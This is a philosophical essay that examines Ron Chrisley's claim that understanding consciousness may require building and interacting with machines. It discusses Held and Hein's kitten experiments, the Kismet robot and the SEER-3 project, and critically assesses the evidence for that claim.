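In *The feasibility of artificial consciousness through the lens of neuroscience*, Aru, Larkum and Shine (2023) doubt that language models are close to being conscious. Their first reason is that the inputs to these models lack the embodied information that our senses give us. This objection applies less to models that take in pictures and sound, although a model given a photograph cannot walk round the object to see the back.

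It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. People with locked-in syndrome can move little more than their eyes and are fully conscious, so consciousness does not require much movement. But they have living bodies and usually a long history of moving them, which no language model has. Behaviour would not settle the matter either. In *Can a machine be conscious?*, Harnad (2003) thinks that a robot able to do everything we can do would probably have feelings, but that we could never be sure. *AI and Consciousness* is more pessimistic and concludes that neither the experts nor anyone else knows the answer or ever will.

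Ziemke's strictest sense of embodiment includes the view that a self and felt experience depend on the way living bodies maintain themselves. On that view, a robot would be no better placed than a language model to have either. Chrisley takes a different position in his work with the AI researcher Aaron Sloman. Sloman and Chrisley's *Virtual machines and consciousness* (2003) starts from the tentative hypothesis that "consciousness" has no well-defined meaning but refers to aspects of information processing in people and animals. In *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* (2016), Chrisley and Sloman deny that they are committed to the view that only biological organisms are conscious. They want a theory to explain how a future household robot could have visual or tactile experiences, and whether current digital technology could produce them or something else, such as partly chemical computation,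 would be needed.

The 2016 paper, which is mainly Chrisley's work, uses virtual machines to explain qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. A virtual machine, such as a word processor, is a system that exists in running software. We can describe a word processor's documents and paragraphs without mentioning transistors. Chrisley and Sloman propose that qualia are properties of whatever virtual-machine states lead people to think and talk about qualia. They argue that qualia are real, but that people are wrong to believe they are private, impossible to describe and directly known.

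The body may have a role in this account, though not a central one. Chrisley and Sloman are interested in systems that can inspect intermediate stages of their own sensory processing and tell changes in the world apart from changes in themselves. For example, a person who taps a lower eyelid can learn that the scene has not really moved. To discover such things, a system seems to need senses and some way of acting on them. That would fit the 2005 AISB symposium *Next Generation approaches to Machine Consciousness*, whose preface Chrisley co-wrote and whose title lists embodiment alongside imagination, development and intersubjectivity. But a simulated agent with a movable simulated eye could have both, so the account seems to leave room for consciousness without a physical body.

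## Understanding minds by building and interacting with machines

Chrisley thinks that people may have to build and handle conscious machines in order to understand them, whether or not such machines would need bodies. The idea goes back to the 2003 article, which, Anderson reports, closed with two proposals. The first is that embodied AI offers concepts for understanding the systems we already build, as well as guidance on building new ones. For example, Shakey was a classical robot, but it worked partly because its makers chose the furniture, and anyone who studied only its program would miss that. The second is that if intelligence really is embodied and interactive, then understanding and evaluating intelligent systems may also be a matter of interacting with them. Anderson thought the first proposal was right. He called the second "extremely intriguing" and hoped that Chrisley would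 spell out its implications.

Chrisley concludes that understanding minds may depend on building and interacting with machines. This doesn't follow from the interactive nature of intelligence alone. Swimming is interactive too, but a physicist who can't swim can explain why a swimmer floats. Chrisley adds the premise that understanding is itself a form of cognition. If cognition in general depends on interaction, then the cognition of the philosophers and engineers who study it may depend on it too.

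### The argument of the 2007 lecture

Chrisley developed the idea in a lecture on 11 July 2007, later published in the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Philosophy of Engineering* (2010). In his online note *Interactive Empiricism*, he writes that the lecture elaborated on ideas he had only hinted at in print, most notably at the end of "Embodied artificial intelligence".

The lecture starts from two intuitions about consciousness. One is that consciousness, like everything else, is at root physical. The other, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the "zombic hunch", is that there could be a zombie, a creature physically identical to a person but with no experience. They can't both be right, because if consciousness is physical, an exact physical copy of a person would have experiences too.

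Chrisley doubts that more facts about the brain would end this conflict, since anything scientists discover about a person's brain would also be true of the zombie's. He regards the problem as conceptual, and illustrates this with a joke about scientists who try to work out whether a tree falling in an empty forest makes a noise, and report that they have solved the problem for elm and birch but not yet for the general case.

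If the fault lies in our concept of consciousness, we should change it, but the new concept must still be a concept of consciousness, or we will only have changed the subject. Chrisley uses gold as his example. The ancients had many false beliefs about gold and did not know its atomic number, which is 79 (the printed lecture has 76, which is osmium), but they were still thinking about the same metal as we are.

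The usual ways to change a concept are to add or drop beliefs and to combine concepts one already has. Chrisley thinks recent debates about consciousness give little hope that these will work, because there seems to be no rational way to talk people into or out of the zombic hunch. He therefore looks for a change that argument alone can't produce, one that comes from experience of the subject matter and follows how things really are. A drug or a blow to the head might also alter someone's concept of consciousness, but nothing would justify the result.

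Learning a skill is a change of this kind. Many people can see one drawing as a duck and then as a rabbit, and Wittgenstein thought that such switches depend on "mastery of a technique". Chrisley suggests that the right concept of consciousness would be a similar ability to move between consciousness as someone experiences it and consciousness as a physical process, and to see that they are the same thing. Text alone can't give anyone a skill. When Chrisley was learning to juggle, a friend's advice helped by drawing his attention to certain aspects of his experience, but only because he was also trying to juggle.

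This leads to interactive empiricism, Chrisley's view that a person can have some concepts only through the experience of acting on the things they are concepts of and sensing what happens as a result, as a cyclist does with a bicycle. Traditional empiricists held that all concepts must be grounded in sense experience, which they tended to picture as arriving from outside. Chrisley's claim covers only some concepts, but for those it requires action as well as sensation. The abstract in his online note uses the same name for a bolder claim, that key breakthroughs in building and understanding consciousness *will* come from making the theorist a working part of the system. Someone could accept the view about concepts and still doubt this prediction.

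In an aside, Chrisley applies his view to a well-known argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Jackson imagines Mary, who knows all the science of colour vision but has never seen red. If she learns something when she first sees it, the science seems to be incomplete. Chrisley replies that the story contradicts itself. He argues that colour scientists need to experience colour to do their work, so Mary could not know everything they know without having seen red. This conclusion seems hasty, because a colour-blind scientist can use instruments and other people's reports. But Chrisley's reply does expose Jackson's assumption that all scientific knowledge can be written down.

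Finally, the lecture argues that building working systems provides the right interaction. Chrisley considers an alternative in which people talk to each other while watching live scans of each other's brains. True interaction would mean altering another person's neurons, which raises ethical problems. He also thinks the gap between neurons and experience is too wide. Similarly, someone who typed in Microsoft Word while watching the computer's circuits on an oscilloscope would be unlikely to learn much about computation. An engineer, by contrast, works through the levels in between, changing something at one level and seeing its effect at the next.

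That is a good reason to prefer building to scanning, but Chrisley's own definition requires the experience to come from interacting with what the concept is of. A potter meets this requirement by working with pots, but a roboticist meets it only if the robot is conscious. Chrisley allows for this by including systems that merely model phenomena related to consciousness. People can learn skills from models such as flight simulators, but the makers of a simulator can check it against a real aircraft, and it is much less clear what would count as checking a model of consciousness.

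People also have a lifetime's experience of interacting with their own consciousness, yet the conflict of intuitions remains. Chrisley could answer that they have practiced only one of the two viewpoints, since nobody watches their own neurons at work. A robot's builder, by contrast, has full access to its mechanism but none to any experience it might have.

### Held and Hein's kittens

Chrisley's main evidence that interaction matters for learning is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day that the kittens spent in pairs in a lit carousel. One kitten could walk, which pulled the other around. The passenger could not move itself about, but it saw much the same things. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens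 that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but the passengers showed no sign of doing so.

Chrisley overstated the result when he told his audience that the passive kitten ended up "more or less blind". The passive kittens failed to use sight to guide their movements, which is a serious deficit, but an animal with that deficit can still see. The deficit also did not have to be permanent. In a follow-up that Hein and colleagues published in 1970, kittens that had first been passive later took the active role for a few hours a day. They learned to stretch out their legs towards an approaching surface, though more slowly than other kittens.

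Another of the 1970 experiments supports Chrisley better. Each kitten had one eye open while it moved itself and the other open while the apparatus carried it. On the visual cliff, the same kitten succeeded with the first eye and failed with the second. It is therefore hard to blame the carried kittens' failure on a general timidity or reluctance to move caused by the ride.

Later work makes it doubtful that walking was essential. Researchers found the original result hard to replicate, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues asked whether the passive kittens had simply paid less attention to their surroundings. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch as they raced round a track, and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups learned to discriminate depth, while kittens that had similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The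 go-cart kittens fit Chrisley's view fairly well, since they had some control over their movement. The kittens that watched the cars fit it less well, because they could move their heads but had no control over what they were watching. If conceptual development resembles the development of sight in kittens, as Chrisley suggests it might, then philosophers may be able to develop their concepts by reading the journals attentively, without building or interacting with machines.

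Held's experiments with adults raise a different difficulty. In 1961 Held and Bossom had people wear prisms that shifted what they saw to one side. Those who walked about learned to correct for the shift, and those who were pushed in a wheelchair did not. People who controlled the wheelchair themselves also failed to adapt in a 1964 study by Held and Mikaelian, who concluded that the feedback has to match the particular behaviour that is adapting. Other researchers did find adaptation without active movement, so this conclusion is not secure. If it is right, interaction alone is not enough. Building robots would certainly make someone better at building robots, but it might not change their concept of consciousness, just as steering a wheelchair did not help people adapt to the prisms.

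None of these experiments tested concepts. The kittens were learning to coordinate sight and movement, whereas people learn many concepts from books, including those of distant stars and extinct animals that they will never act upon. The experiments make it more plausible that some abilities need interaction, but they can't show that having the concept of consciousness is one of them. Chrisley's case for that depends on his comparison with the duck-rabbit.

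### Kismet's eyebrows

Chrisley thinks that a person who interacts with a machine can be a useful part of it, as well as being changed by it. Cynthia Breazeal and others at MIT built Kismet, a robot head with an expressive face. Chrisley suggests, only half seriously, that Kismet's eyebrows were the biggest engineering advance in AI of the previous twenty years.

In Chrisley's account, Kismet had to learn to follow objects with its eyes, and it could learn this only if the objects moved at a suitable speed and distance. When a trainer held a toy too close, Kismet jerked back and raised its eyebrows. The trainer took this as alarm and moved the toy back to a distance where the robot could learn. The trainer needed no instructions, because people respond to a startled face without thinking. The engineers had in effect made human reflexes part of the robot's control system.

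Breazeal and Scassellati describe their aim in much the same way in *Infant-like Social Interactions between a Robot and a Human Caretaker*. A human infant's emotions help to keep its carer's behaviour within limits that suit learning, and Breazeal and Scassellati wanted the robot to regulate how intensely people engaged with it. Reports from the time suggest that Kismet's backing away helped, as well as its eyebrows. Electronic Design's *MIT Scientists Create A More "Sociable" Robot* points out that backing away also let Kismet see more clearly by increasing its distance from the object. According to Time's *The Machine Nurturer*, the robot withdrew with a look of bewilderment when an object suddenly appeared. Finding out how much the eyebrows contributed would require comparing Kismet with a version whose face stayed still.

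Even without that comparison, Kismet is a convincing example of a system whose learning loop includes a person. But the person did not have to be a philosopher or understand anything about the robot. The example therefore supports only half of what Chrisley wants, because he also wants the loop to improve the concepts of the people in it.

Chrisley combines the two halves in a proposal for designing a conscious machine. Engineers would first build a system that was likely to change how they thought about consciousness. They would then use their new concepts to design a second system, which would change their thinking again, and so on. Chrisley found a precedent in Frank Herbert's 1966 novel *Destination: Void*, in which the planners of a space mission don't know what consciousness is. They put a crew of clones on a ship that will fail unless the crew creates a conscious machine, and crises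 on the ship force the crew to work out what "consciousness" means.

This method is attractive because researchers can start without knowing where it will lead. That also makes it risky, because an error at one stage can carry over into the next. Kismet shows how this might happen. Chrisley says that the robot had no experiences and could not be startled, but that people responded as if it were startled. If engineers concluded from Kismet that an expressive face is a large part of consciousness, they might give the next robot a better face. People would find that robot even more convincing, and the engineers would take this as progress.

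### SEER-3 and the content of visual experience

Chrisley's own attempt at this kind of engineering was SEER-3, a project he described in a 2007 paper with Joel Parthemore. It aimed to specify the non-conceptual content of visual experience, which is how an experience presents the world independently of whether the subject has the concepts needed to describe it. For example, someone looking at a hillside in autumn sees far more shades of brown than they have concepts for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* explains that philosophers also use the notion for creatures that have no concepts at all, since any content their states have must be non-conceptual.

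A scientist who wants to explain a particular experience has to specify which experience it is, and words alone are not enough to specify this kind of content. Gamez (2007), in *Progress in machine consciousness*, describes several techniques for doing so that Chrisley proposed in 1995, well before the exchange with Anderson. One was to list the perceptual, computational or robotic states and abilities that are sufficient for having the content. Another was to build or demonstrate a system with those abilities.

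A photograph would not solve the problem, because a camera records what reaches the lens, which is not the same as how the scene looks to someone. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, yet the rest of the room doesn't usually seem blurred to them. SEER-3 is based on the sensorimotor theory of the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë, which holds that seeing depends on a practical grasp of how one's sensations would change if one moved. On this theory, what a creature sees at a given moment would include what it expects to find by looking elsewhere.

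SEER-3 turned this theory into a procedure, using a robot dog, the Aibo ERS-7, with a camera in its head. As Calì (2022) explains in *Philosophical, Experimental and Synthetic Phenomenology*, the robot scanned a scene by moving its head and formed expectations about what it would sense after a given movement. It also checked whether the input had changed and whether it matched those expectations. The program drew a map from both the sensations and the expectations. Each mark's position showed how far the head would have to turn, horizontally and vertically, to bring that part of the scene into the centre of view.

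Suppose the robot has looked at a red ball and turned away, and it expects to see red again if it turns its head 20 degrees to the right and 5 degrees up. The program puts a red mark at that position on the map. If somebody then removes the ball, the mark stays until the robot looks again or detects the change. The map can therefore show how the room seems to the robot even when the room has changed, which a photograph taken at that moment could not do.

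The robot did not have to be conscious for this to be useful, because Chrisley and Parthemore were using it to model a hypothetical organism whose experience they wanted to specify. The map's accuracy therefore depends on their theory of which robot states correspond to experience, and Calì rejects that theory. He points to amodal completion, in which people see a partly hidden shape as continuing behind whatever covers it. Experimenters can make the effect disappear and return by altering the pattern, whatever the observer remembers or expects. Calì concludes that perception is independent of expectation, and that movement is coordinated with how things look but does not determine it. He recommends replacing the sensorimotor theory in SEER-3. If he is right, the program put expectations into the map that are not part of the experience.

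In the Royal Academy of Engineering lecture, Chrisley presents SEER-3 as an example of how interacting with one's own machines could help one understand consciousness. But the project produced visual maps, which anyone can look at. If people who have never worked with the robot can read its maps correctly, then someone had to build the robot, but the rest of us can learn from the results without interacting with it. Chrisley's view predicts that people who have worked with the robot will read the maps better. One could test this by showing both groups new maps and asking them what the robot would do next.

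### Better concepts and changed intuitions

Suppose a philosopher who has the zombic hunch spends five years building robots and then finds that she no longer has it. Chrisley would hope that she has acquired a better concept of consciousness. She may instead have grown fond of her robots or adopted her colleagues' opinions. She would probably feel the same sense of insight in each case, so she couldn't tell from that feeling why she had lost the hunch.

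Chrisley requires the new concept to be about the same thing as the old one. He and Sloman face the same requirement in their paper on qualia in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2016), since opponents may object that their revised account is no longer about qualia. They answer with a causal theory of reference, which allows a word to refer to something that its users have described badly. This answers the objection, at least for those who accept the theory, but it doesn't show that a concept has improved, because even someone who believed that gold was solid sunlight would be referring to gold.

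The modern concept of gold was better because it let people do things they could not do before, such as explain why gold and fool's gold behave differently. A better concept of consciousness ought to bring comparable gains. The philosopher who has built robots might be able to predict how people will describe an illusion that nobody has tried before. She should also be able to explain why the zombic hunch was so attractive. Chrisley and Sloman accept a similar duty in the 2016 paper, where they say that anyone who thinks qualia differ from how they seem must explain why they seem that way.

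An experiment could separate some of these possibilities. One group of philosophers would build a system that models perception, another would read about the same system for the same number of hours, and a third would spend that time with a robot that had a charming face but very simple internal workings. If only the builders became better at predicting what people report, that would support Chrisley's view. If the builders and the group with the charming robot lost the zombic hunch at the same rate, and neither improved at prediction, the change would look like only a shift in intuition.

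But no such test could refute the zombic hunch. A zombie would give the same reports as the person it duplicates, so a concept that predicts reports perfectly would fit both. Chrisley could say that this is why he wants a skill of seeing two things as one rather than more evidence. But a philosopher who wrongly sees two things as one gets no clear sign of the mistake, as a cyclist who lacks the skill of riding does by falling off.

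Chrisley said in the lecture that a proper evaluation of his proposal would look for examples in the history of engineering, and admitted that he had not done this. He thought the possibility was worth considering even if there were no examples, because some breakthroughs might depend on it. That is reasonable for a new idea, but the lecture gives no historical case in which building something resolved a philosophical problem.

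Sadi Carnot's 1824 study of how much work a steam engine could get from heat led to thermodynamics and a new concept of heat. Without steam engines, he would have had little reason to ask the question. But Carnot reasoned on paper about an ideal engine that nobody could build, and students have learned the new concept from textbooks ever since. The case suggests that engineering can prompt a conceptual advance, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that a person must interact with the machines to have the concept.
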